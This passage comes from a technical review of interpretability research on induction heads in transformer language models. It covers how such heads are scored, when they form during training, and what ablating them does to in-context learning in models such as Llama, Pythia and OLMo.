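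The translation head's copying score of 0.20 is low compared with the other heads' scores but well above chance, so the head does copy random tokens to some extent. The score counts only the head's direct effect on the logits. If the head passes on a word's meaning, and later layers turn that meaning into a French or German token, the score misses most of the head's contribution. Olsson and colleagues suspected something similar, because the head did not always directly raise the correct translation's logit even when it attended to the right word. The score may also be low because they forgot the start marker in the copying test, which gave anomalously low scores to some heads that matched prefixes in real text.

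Olsson and colleagues set no minimum score, so the translation head met their definition, but a stricter survey could easily exclude it. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), a study of arithmetic in small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, multiplies a prefix-matching score by its own copying score. Multiplying the figures in the table would give 0.67 for the literal copying head, 0.65 for the pattern-matching head and 0.17 for the translation head. Prefix matching alone would rank the translation head above the literal copying head. A definition based on copying single tokens therefore fits poorly when the output is related to the attended word but not identical to it.

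The three heads show that a head which copies random text can also do more abstract work. Because they were selected examples, we can't tell from them how many such heads do.

### Choosing the cut-off and the tokens

Induction scores form a continuum, so moving a threshold slightly can change how many heads in a model count as induction heads. Olsson and colleagues saw a distinct group of heads well above chance, but the distribution was less sharp in their full-size models than in their small ones. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also found that induction scores declined gradually from one head to the next, whereas the top three duplicate-token heads scored well above the rest.

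*Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) ranks heads by prefix-matching score and takes the top k instead. This makes it easy to compare groups of equal size, but the method returns k "induction heads" even from a model that has none.

The test text varies as well. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) follows the default in TransformerLens, a widely used software library, which repeats 50 random tokens once. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* repeats 1,000 common tokens, and *The Readout Shortcut* uses only digits, operators and common mathematical tokens. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested SpiritLM, a model that handles both speech and text, on speech tokens, text tokens and a mixture. The high-scoring heads were distributed similarly for all three inputs, but their scores differed.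 The same score may therefore mean different things in different studies.

Tokens that rarely appeared in training are another problem because a model may handle them erratically. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) avoided them in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* by shuffling the tokens of real documents.

### Heads at rest, short windows and shared keys

Many heads, like the toy models' induction heads, place most of their attention on the first token when their function does not apply to the input, a pattern known as an attention sink. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that the induction heads of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models looked like pure sinks on generic text, but on repeated random tokens their share of attention on the correct target reached 0.84 to 0.93.

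A high score therefore shows what a head can do on text that requires it, and such text may be rare. In an extreme case, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gave one head in Gemma-2-2B an induction score of 0.94, the highest of the model's 208 heads, but ranked it 203rd by activity on generic text.

Sinks also distort comparisons of attention weights, because the first token often contributes little to a head's output even when it receives most of the attention. Feucht and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.6 and the correct target 0.4, but the first token's value vector is a tenth as long as the target's. The target's corrected share is 0.4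 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 0.87.

Some heads have a stricter limit, a sliding window that lets each position attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Many heads in the full-size models of Olsson and colleagues have one. When the repeated sequence is 50 tokens long, the target is 49 places back, and when it is 1,000 tokens long, the target is 999 places back. A head with a 512-token window could score 0.9 on the shorter test but must score zero on the longer one, so a survey needs to report the repeat length with the scores.

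Many newer models save memory through grouped-query attention, in which several heads keep their own queries but share keys and values. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads in each layer but only four sets of keys and values. Every query head still has its own attention pattern, so a researcher can compute its prefix-matching score as usual. Isolating the head's contribution is harder, because changing one shared value affects all seven heads that use it.

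*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Qwen2.5 models, whose attention heads share keys and values, with three Pythia models, whose heads do not. The best head in each Qwen2.5 model put between 0.87 and 0.97 of its attention on the correct token in random text, against 0.67 to 0.88 for Pythia. The families differed far more in how many heads the behaviour depended on. Reaching 80% damage required ablating two to six heads in the Qwen2.5 models, but 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models. Venkatesh attributes this difference to the sharing of keys and values, but the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training procedure. The best head in Pythia-160M scored 0.67 although the model predicted the repeated token worse than random guessing would, so a fairly high attention score does not guarantee that the model can do the task.

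*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studied a model that compresses keys and values into a single shared vector. All five induction heads it detected were in layer 12, and the paper suggests that the compression forces them into the same layer. It tested the heads on 50 short passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, rather than on random tokens, so it may have missed heads that such passages rarely activate.

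### Words made of several tokens

A model often has to copy a word made of several tokens. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "waxwing", which their tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A token-level induction head at a later "w" attends to the earlier "ax" and copies it. This works for exact repetition, but a translation may split into a different number of tokens that don't correspond to the original ones. The researchers therefore looked for heads that copy a whole word at once.

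They built a prompt from random tokens followed by a multi-token name or word, a line break, and the same random tokens again. The second half ended with the first token of the word. They also made a corrupted prompt whose first half held different random tokens, so that it contained nothing useful to copy. Then they took one head's output at the last random token before the word in the intact prompt and patched it into the same place in the corrupted one. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the tokens of the word,

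concept-copying score = average of P(c₂ with the patch) − P(c₂ without it)

The test measures how patching a head changes the probability of the word's second token, c₂. The model is about to predict c₁ at the patched position, so a head that copies one token at a time should raise only the probability of c₁. A head that also raises the later probability of c₂ probably carries information about the whole word. For comparison, the token-copying score replaces the word with random tokens and measures the rise in the probability of the first one.

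Feucht and colleagues calculated both scores in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, using 1,024 names and phrases. The two scores were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. The top concept-copying heads were mostly in early-to-middle layers, while the top token-copying heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. Some heads made the second of two random tokens more likely, but the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words, so the concept heads were not simply copying any two tokens in a row.

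The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", was about to repeat, token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b attended to "window" in the earlier occurrence, and concept-copying heads attended to "ane". Across all heads in that model, token-copying scores correlated at 0.63 with attention to the next token, and concept-copying scores correlated at 0.44 with attention to the last token of the word. When the researchers ablated each group, concept-copying heads mattered more for translation and token-copying heads mattered more for copying nonsense.

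Token-copying heads and concept heads are not fully separate. Head 2 in layer 11 of Llama-2-7b had the third-highest token-copying score but also attended to the ends of words. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues described may be a similar mixture, since it scored 0.85 for prefix matching on random tokens, while concept heads in Llama-2-7b reached at most about 0.20 on a comparable measure. Searching by prefix matching alone would miss most concept heads.

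### Following a small disturbance through the layers

Scores for single heads leave out the MLPs and the joint effect of many weak heads. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, measured induction in the residual stream as a whole. He shrank the input vector at one position slightly, typically by 5%, and recorded how much the residual stream changed at every later position and layer:

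x′_i = (1 − ε) x_i, response at j = ‖x′_j − x_j‖

The test text was a sequence of 64 random tokens repeated once. Suppose the disturbed token is the first B, in "A B". The second B is 64 positions after it, and the second A, where the model has to predict B, is 63 positions after it. A response that peaks at a distance of 63 shows that information about B has reached the position where it is needed for induction, while a peak at 64 shows only that the model has linked identical tokens.

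Luick found the peak at 63 in the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2 XL. The peak started at 64 in Gemma's early layers and moved to 63 mostly between about layers 15 and 20 of 26. The shift was similarly smooth in GPT-2 XL, but in Llama the peak moved back and forth several times before settling. For weak disturbances, doubling ε doubled the response, so the result did not depend on the particular strength used.

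The single-head survey in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* is consistent with this. It found Gemma-2-2B's strongest induction head in layer 15 and others in layers 4, 17 and 22, and Luick observed a jump in the response from attention in layer 22. But across the whole model, MLPs contributed almost as much to the response as attention, and head scores do not measure the MLP contribution. Luick's method cannot identify which heads are responsible, and he did not test it on real text.

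### Spectral probe-circuits

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, combined an attention score with two further checks. One measures how much a head's output varies from prompt to prompt. Xu collected the output vectors of a head over many prompts in a matrix and computed its singular values σ_i, which show how strongly the outputs extend in different directions. The participation ratio is

PR = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i = σ_i² / Σ_k σ_k²

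PR is 1 if the output always points the same way and 20 if it spreads evenly over 20 directions. Xu summed PR minus 1 across training checkpoints to favour heads whose output stayed varied. This requires no labels, so researchers can use it to flag specialised heads before they know what those heads do.

In a 51-million-parameter model that had to retrieve a codeword from a story, PR rose from about 2 to 22–25 in four heads as the model learned the task. Ablating those heads cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while accuracy was 85% after ablating four other heads in the same layer. Xu trained the model six times from different random starting points, and PR identified a different group of heads each time, so knowing a head's index from one run is little help in finding the corresponding heads in another.

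The next step is to screen all heads by dividing each head's attention to the induction target by a baseline. Xu gives the baseline as 1/(T − k), where T is the number of tokens in the prompt and k is the number of targets. With that baseline, the ratio could not exceed 255 in a 256-token prompt with one target, yet Xu reports induction heads with ratios as high as 681. The calculation evidently used each head's actual attention to other positions instead. The threshold of 50 therefore does not correspond to a fixed share of attention and cannot be converted into a prefix-matching score.

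Finally, Xu ablated the selected heads together and compared the damage with that from removing equally many random heads in the same layers. The task was to complete a single repeated pair in random text. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token:

| Model | Heads selected | Accuracy before | Selected heads removed | Random heads removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
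| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

The selected heads mattered in all three models, but the models could barely do the task even before any heads were removed. OLMo answered only 1% of the 2,000 prompts correctly, or 20 prompts. In OLMoE, removing random heads also caused much of the accuracy loss. Xu then selected a larger group of heads in Pythia 1B and drew eight new random groups matched to it. Accuracy after removing a random group ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%, so a comparison with only one random group can mislead.

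In these larger models, the participation ratio did little to help find induction heads. Between 54% and 78% of heads attended mainly to the first token, and the ratio ranked general-purpose heads from the first two layers above the induction heads. Xu had to screen every head for induction, including those that attended mainly to the first token. Removing just one such head from Pythia 410M halved induction accuracy. The resulting method is close to prefix matching with an ablation test added.

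Xu also tested heads on natural text. At places in web pages where the next token had already appeared earlier, removing OLMoE's four selected heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random ones. This is evidence that heads found on artificial text also help the model predict real text. It is less certain that they do so by induction, because the test did not require the earlier occurrence to follow a copy of the current token. Removing a head that simply favours words already used, of the kind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspected in their toy model, would also have reduced accuracy.

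## Evidence from training: when induction heads appear and what happens without them

A score from a finished model can show that a head copies, but not how the model came to use its context. To study that, researchers can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and compare when induction heads appear with when predictions improve. They can also alter the training and check whether the two still change together.

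### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. For about the first 2.5 billion training tokens, models with more than one layer had a loss at the 500th token of the context that was less than 0.15 nats (units of loss using the natural logarithm) below their loss at the 50th. By about 5 billion training tokens, the gap had reached roughly 0.4 nats, where it stayed. This means that, on a geometric average, the models gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

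Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window. The training loss also fell faster for a while, leaving a bump in an otherwise smooth curve. Olsson and colleagues called this combination the phase change. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

Losses on individual tokens suggest that copying caused much of the improvement. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models improved most on tokens that completed a repeated sequence, such as the last token of "Dursleys". They got worse where the text broke a pattern. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", they gave less probability to the first "Mrs Potter" than they had before the phase change. Copying would explain this error, but a general improvement in language modelling would not.

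More than 75% of the final in-context learning score developed during this window. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the training settings that could explain the timing, and some small models trained on different data behaved the same way. They still urged caution. They had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, so changes at different times could look simultaneous, and other combinations of heads might have formed at the same time as induction heads. Other mechanisms may also contribute more later in training, even though the score stays constant, because the loss at the 50th token keeps falling and a gap of 0.4 nats becomes harder to maintain.

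### Timing in other models

The number of tokens a model needs before induction heads form depends on how it is trained. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* compared models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the number of training tokens, N, at which prefix-matching scores start to rise:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the batch size, the number of texts the model processes before each weight update, and C is the length of each text in tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986. When the batch size doubles, induction heads appear after about 1.55 times as many tokens but 23% fewer updates. Model size had no significant effect, which agrees with Olsson and colleagues, who saw similar timing in small and large models.

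All Pythia models process 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens per update, and the formula predicts that induction heads appear after about 0.8 billion tokens with these settings. Since the settings are the same across the family, the evidence on the effects of batch size and text length comes mainly from smaller models that the researchers trained themselves, with at most 350 million parameters.

The training text also has to make copying useful. Models trained on passages of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads, probably because such short passages rarely repeat a pair of tokens. The same study included 60 small models trained on text generated from English token-pair frequencies, which varied in how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it again. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed if the same token followed again at least 30% of the time.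 When it followed again only 10% of the time, they never formed, however often tokens recurred.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined public checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which differ in training data or architecture. Xu counted heads whose attention to the induction target was at least 50 times a baseline:

| Model | Training data | Earliest checkpoint (tokens) | Three or more induction heads by | Length of training |
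| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | The Pile | 2 million | 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | DCLM | 2 billion | 23 billion | 3,048 billion |
| OLMoE | DCLM | 20 billion | 20 billion | 5,117 billion |

The fourth column gives upper limits, because the heads could have formed at any time since the previous checkpoint. OLMoE already had induction heads at its earliest public checkpoint. In Pythia, the head that was strongest at the end of training was at 3.9 times the baseline after 1.1 billion tokens and 172 times after 6.3 billion. A separate calibration test in the paper found a Pythia head at 125 times the baseline after about 2.1 billion tokens. Pythia's induction heads therefore seem to have formed near the predicted time, slightly before the window of Olsson and colleagues.

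The OLMo result is less clear because one of Xu's tables implies that a head had passed the threshold by 2 billion tokens, while the text says that induction appeared at about 10 billion. The OLMo and OLMoE checkpoints show that induction forms within the first 1% of very long training runs, but they are too far apart to test whether it forms in a narrow window.

*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) found a later jump in accuracy at copying from the context, at about 15 billion tokens, long after the training loss had levelled off at 5 billion. Three models with different batch sizes learned to copy after about 38,000 updates each, so the number of updates mattered more than the number of tokens. The formula predicts fewer updates for larger batches, although the paper that introduced it found that this effect weakened above a batch size of 128. Differences in learning rate and in the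 measure of copying may explain some of the delay, but neither study establishes how much.

The heads that perform induction can also change during training. Xu compared the induction heads at the first checkpoint that had any with those at the last. Of all the heads in either group, only 29% to 33% were in both. OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1, while another rose from 25 to 165. In OLMo, heads joined the group but none left. The heads responsible for an ability can therefore change while the ability stays steady, although new heads may still use the same algorithm.

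Heads that attend mainly to the first token became a majority by 264 billion training tokens in OLMo and by 419 billion in OLMoE, more than ten times as many tokens as induction heads took to appear. Attention heads in general therefore do not take their final form during the phase change.

### Making induction easier or unnecessary

To test whether the link was causal, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could perform induction without help from an earlier layer. They mixed the key at each position with the key at the position before it, a change they called smeared keys:

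k′_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j, α is a number that each head learns during training, and σ converts α into a share between 0 and 1. The mixed key contains information about the previous token, which an ordinary induction head has to get from a previous-token head.

Suppose σ(α) is 0.2, and a query scores 10 against the key of an identical token and 0 against any other. In "A B x y A", the key at B is a mixture of 20% B's key and 80% A's, so the final A's query scores 8 there. It scores only 2 at each A, where A's own key makes up 20% of the mixture. The head therefore puts nearly all its attention on B, as the two-layer circuit does.

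With smeared keys, one-layer models developed the in-context learning that they ordinarily lack, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual. This is stronger evidence than co-occurrence, because the intervention made induction easier and in-context learning changed as predicted. The one-layer result also shows that a large gain doesn't require heads in different layers to work together.

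However, smeared keys could also help other mechanisms that use the previous token. Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They concluded that induction heads were the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, though larger models may also use other mechanisms.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) added a separate component for copying to models with 1.7 billion parameters. On 64 random tokens repeated once, these models had four heads with induction scores above 0.3, while ordinary models had 13 to 15, yet the modified models copied better. Attention heads seem to do less of the copying when another component can do it, so a model with few induction heads may still copy well.

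### Why induction heads form suddenly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used two-layer attention-only transformers to study why the phase change is abrupt even though training changes weights in small steps. Each prompt contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then an image of one of the two characters again. The labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label.

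The model first reached about 50% accuracy by dividing its predictions between the two labels in the prompt. Its accuracy stayed there for a while, then rose abruptly to 99.99% as heads in the second layer learned to attend to the correct label.

To find out what set the timing, Singh and colleagues fixed parts of the computation at their ideal values from the start of training and let the rest learn. They called this clamping:

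| Part fixed from the start | Part left to learn | How the loss fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | The whole circuit | A plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 updates |
| First-layer attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | A sharper drop over about 75,000 updates |
| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 updates |
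| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | A smooth exponential |

The researchers concluded that three parts interact to produce the jump: the previous-token step, matching in the QK circuit, and copying in the OV circuit. Earlier explanations had emphasised the first two, but copying also affected when the jump occurred.

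A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how gradual learning can produce a sudden jump. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts. The circuit works when their product is 1, so the loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)²

Training increases a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc)bc. If all three strengths are 0.1, this expression is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1 and a is 0.1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Each part learns slowly while the others are weak, which produces the plateau, and learning speeds up as they all grow.

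Singh and colleagues used this breakdown to explain the effects of different training data. Adding more kinds of character delayed matching but not copying, while adding more labels delayed copying but not matching. They suggested that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but did not test this.

A model restricted to one head in its second layer still learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly than a model with eight. Several heads may therefore form because they speed up training, even when one would eventually be enough.

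### In-context strategies that fade

Under some conditions, in-context learning appears and later disappears. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied this in small transformers trained on a similar image task, except that each character kept the same label throughout training, so the models could memorise the labels as well as look them up in the prompt.

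The models first learned in context, by matching images and copying labels. With longer training, a hybrid strategy called context-constrained in-weights learning took over. The model stored the link between a character and its label in its weights but still needed the label to appear somewhere in the prompt. The two strategies competed but also shared parts of the network, and the hybrid's slow growth helped in-context learning emerge. When the query image was identical to one in the prompt, the hybrid lost its advantage and in-context learning persisted.

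Copying may be more likely to persist in language models, since new documents keep introducing names and phrases that the weights do not contain. The toy result still shows that a finished model may not rely on a mechanism that appeared early in training.

### Training without a reward for copying

Yin and Steinhardt found signs that some induction heads later become function-vector heads, so the induction phase might be a necessary step towards other abilities. Şahin and colleagues tested this with an altered training run.

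The HAPAX method omits from the loss any token that induction could predict by copying. In "A B x A B", the model still reads the last B but is not trained to predict it. A repeated token that does not complete a repeated pair stays in the loss, because induction cannot predict it. The main experiment used models with 1 billion parameters and Pythia's training settings.

At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than that of an ordinary model. Only one of its heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads. Its induction-like attention developed gradually, without the usual sudden rise.

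A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, served as a control for the effect of training on fewer tokens. After 5,000 updates, it repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. The choice of omitted tokens, rather than their number, therefore caused HAPAX's loss of copying.

The effect on few-shot tasks depended on where the answer came from. Each prompt below contained five solved examples:

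| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the first of three listed words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Find a person's name in a text | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Give a country's capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Change a verb from present to past | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Classify sentiment | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| Classify sentiment, correct label absent from the examples | 2.7% | 36.8% |

HAPAX did much worse when it had to select an answer from the prompt, but better at capitals and past tenses. These comparisons need care, as the sentiment results show. The sentiment task has few possible labels, so the correct one often appears among the examples, where a model can copy it. When the researchers excluded the correct label, every label in the examples was wrong, so copying one could only hurt performance.

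HAPAX scored slightly below the ordinary model across the 34 tasks that normally call for an answer from outside the prompt. But when the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, HAPAX averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Some of this lead may come from a reduction in harmful copying, so it doesn't show that HAPAX grasps the tasks better. Both models began to improve at about the same point in training, so weaker copying did not delay these abilities in HAPAX.

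A stricter version also left out repetitions with similar tokens, such as the same word with and without a space before it. It excluded 52.5% of all tokens and reduced copying accuracy by 89%. Average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the correct answer excluded. Stronger suppression of copying may have harmed other abilities, but the stricter rule also removed much more ordinary training signal, and the random control matched only the milder version.

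When Şahin and colleagues measured the token-loss difference only where copying could not predict the answer, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of HAPAX. The abrupt rise that Olsson and colleagues measured in the original phase change therefore seems to consist mostly of better copying.

These results suggest that induction heads play a large role in in-context learning as measured by loss, and in few-shot tasks whose answers appear in the prompt. They also suggest that a model may not need to go through the usual induction phase before it can learn other few-shot tasks. Two further training runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends, although accuracy on many tasks was low. Translation accuracy, for example, averaged 4.3% in the ordinary model and 6.1% in HAPAX.

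However, HAPAX did not eliminate induction. The model kept about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy on repeated random tokens, and weak induction might be enough to help other abilities develop. Some induction may persist because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, and later heads can use their output. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a trained layer with previous-token heads into an untrained model, the highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

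HAPAX models still developed function-vector heads and the concept heads that Feucht and colleagues had linked to word-level translation. Ablating the function-vector heads showed that they mattered for the tasks. Testing whether both types can form with no induction at all would require suppressing induction more strongly while leaving the rest of training intact. Şahin and colleagues cite Wang and Murfet (2026), who prevented induction heads from forming in a 3-million-parameter model by changing how much individual tokens counted in training.

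## Switching off induction heads in large models

Researchers switch off, or ablate, attention heads in a finished model as it runs to find out what the model relies on. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations in their small models, removing one head at a time and recording how much the loss-based in-context learning score changed. In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

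Models with MLPs gave less clear results. In one six-layer model, removing an induction head moved the score in the opposite direction. Removing an attention head also changes what later MLPs compute, so the effect of removal doesn't measure the head's own contribution. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models. Later studies ran them on publicly available models with billions of parameters, mostly measuring few-shot accuracy instead of loss.

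### Ways to remove a head

A researcher who removes a head has to decide what later layers will receive instead of its output. There are four common choices:

| Method | What changes | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | The output becomes a vector of zeros | Later layers may receive something unlike anything they met in training |
| Mean ablation | The output becomes its average over many texts | The average depends on the texts and may still carry useful information |
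| Resample ablation | The output comes from a run on another text | The other text may bring in misleading information |
| Attention knockout | The head can no longer attend to chosen positions | Its attention moves elsewhere, so it still writes something |

Suppose a head adds 4 in some direction when it finds a match and 2 when it doesn't. If matches occur half the time, its average output is 3, which later layers treat as a constant background. Mean ablation replaces the output with 3, so it removes only the signal about matches. Zero ablation replaces it with 0, which also removes the background, so a drop in accuracy could come from either loss.

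Attention knockout leaves the head in place but sets its scores for certain positions to minus infinity before the softmax. If the head had put 0.7 of its attention on a blocked token, 0.2 on the start marker and 0.1 on another word, the last two weights would rise to 0.67 and 0.33. This tests whether the head's usefulness depends on information from the blocked positions.

### Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B

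In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score, measured on 50 random tokens repeated four times, and did not test the heads for copying. About 3% of Llama's heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest scored 0.98.

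They then removed the top 1% or 3% of heads, about 10 or 31 in Llama and 23 or 69 in InternLM2. Their main experiments used mean ablation, with averages taken over unrelated text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

Each prompt listed labelled sequences and ended with an unlabelled one. In the letter-repetition task, "V S V S" had the label "Foo" because it repeats a pair, and "D Y P A" had the label "Bar" because it doesn't. In a word task, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". If the query was "mango shark", the examples could not include "mango monkey", so the model could not succeed by matching identical words. A harder version mixed the categories into four separately labelled classes. Guessing would give 50% accuracy with two labels and 25% with four.

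The table shows accuracy with ten examples for two labels and twenty for four:

| Model and task | Full model | 1% induction heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed | Induction pattern blocked in 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, letter repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 58.7% |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 98.3% | 82.2% |
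| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3% | 55.2% | 40.8% | 71.4% | 45.2% |
| InternLM2, letter repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 84.1% | 61.2% |
| InternLM2, word pairs, two labels | 95.6% | 90.0% | 89.1% | 96.3% | 83.3% |
| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3% | 67.9% | 41.3% | 73.1% | 37.4% |

Removing about ten induction heads from Llama lowered its accuracy on letter repetition by 31.6 points, while removing ten random heads lowered it by 5.4. With 3% of heads removed, accuracy was close to chance. On two-label word pairs, removing 3% of heads lowered accuracy to 51.6% with five examples but only to 69.4% with ten, so the extra examples made up for part of the loss.

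Crosbie and Shutova also used existing language datasets, where a model can often answer without any examples. For these, they measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. When judging whether a sentence expresses an opinion, Llama scored 52.6% without examples and 74.7% with ten, a benefit of 22.1 points. After they removed 1% of heads, it scored 52.7% and 60.7%, so the benefit fell by 64% to 8.0 points. Removing random heads instead reduced the benefit by 12%.

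These percentages mislead when the original benefit is small. The paper reports that Llama lost 113% of the benefit on film-review sentiment, but the full model had gained only 2.2 points from the examples. Removing 3% of heads did less harm on this task than removing 1%. On hate-speech detection, removing 1% slightly increased the benefit.

Removing induction heads hurt Llama's sentiment classification much more when the labels were arbitrary, because the model has to learn what such labels mean from the examples in the prompt. With the labels "Positive" and "Negative", removing 1% of heads lowered ten-example accuracy from 94.6% to 92.5%. With "Foo" and "Bar", accuracy fell from 94.0% to 70.7%, while removing random heads lowered it by one point. InternLM2 lost only 0.7 points on sentiment with arbitrary labels, but 18.4 points when it had to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

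### Blocking the pattern instead of the head

To test whether these heads work by induction, Crosbie and Shutova blocked attention from each token to whatever directly followed earlier tokens of the same kind. For example, after "mango monkey: Foo", a later "grape" could not attend to "monkey", and a later colon could not attend to "Foo". On the letter tasks, they blocked attention only to tokens that followed labels, colons and line breaks.

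In Llama, blocking this pattern did nearly as much harm as removing the heads, except on the word-pair task with ten examples. There, blocking it in 3% of heads lowered scores by 17.2 and 18.3 points on the two versions of the task, while removing those heads lowered them by 30.0 and 32.2. In InternLM2, blocking did more harm than removal. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign of how much the heads depend on the pattern. Redirected attention could also explain it, because a head that attends to the wrong tokens may output something misleading, whereas mean ablation replaces the head's output with a constant.

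The knockout shows that the heads matter because of the information they take from these positions. It is weaker evidence about how they come to attend to those positions. Every label follows a colon, so the block stops the final colon from attending to any label, correct or incorrect. It would therefore disable any head that gathers information from the labels, whether or not it works by induction.

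Crosbie and Shutova repeated the removals with zero ablation. On the first word task with ten examples, removing 3% of Llama's heads lowered the score by 20.2 points, compared with 30.0 with the original method. On letter repetition in InternLM2, the drop was 19.4 points, compared with 15.6, so neither method consistently caused the larger drop.

The choice of random control heads made a larger difference. In the zero-ablation experiments, the control heads came from any layer except the last, and removing 3% of them lowered Llama's score on letter repetition by 0.1 points. In the mean-ablation experiments, the control heads came from the same layers as the induction heads, and the score fell by 11.6 points. The two methods did similar damage when applied to the induction heads on this task, so the choice of layers probably explains much of the gap. If control heads are not matched by layer,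 the comparison can exaggerate how much induction heads matter relative to other heads.

### Heads that carry the task

A head with a high prefix-matching score may also do other things, and switching it off stops those too. Yin and Steinhardt therefore compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

Function-vector heads carry a representation of the task, called a function vector, which researchers can extract and add to the model's computation on another prompt. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt first averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving opposites. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that a prompt might begin "hot: small, big: cold" and no longer demonstrate the task. Finally, they inserted one head's average output into the run on the shuffled prompt:

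function-vector score = P(correct answer with the inserted output) − P(correct answer without it)

If the query is "fast" and inserting the average raises the probability of "slow" from 0.10 to 0.16, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. The average came from prompts with different queries, so it probably carries information about the task rather than the answer "slow" itself.

As a check, Yin and Steinhardt added up the average outputs of the top 2% of heads and inserted the sum a third of the way through each model. On shuffled prompts, this recovered most of the accuracy that intact examples give, except in Pythia 2.8B.

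Function-vector heads tended to sit slightly deeper than induction heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap at all, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were related. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

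Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads by mean ablation and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to score heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads.

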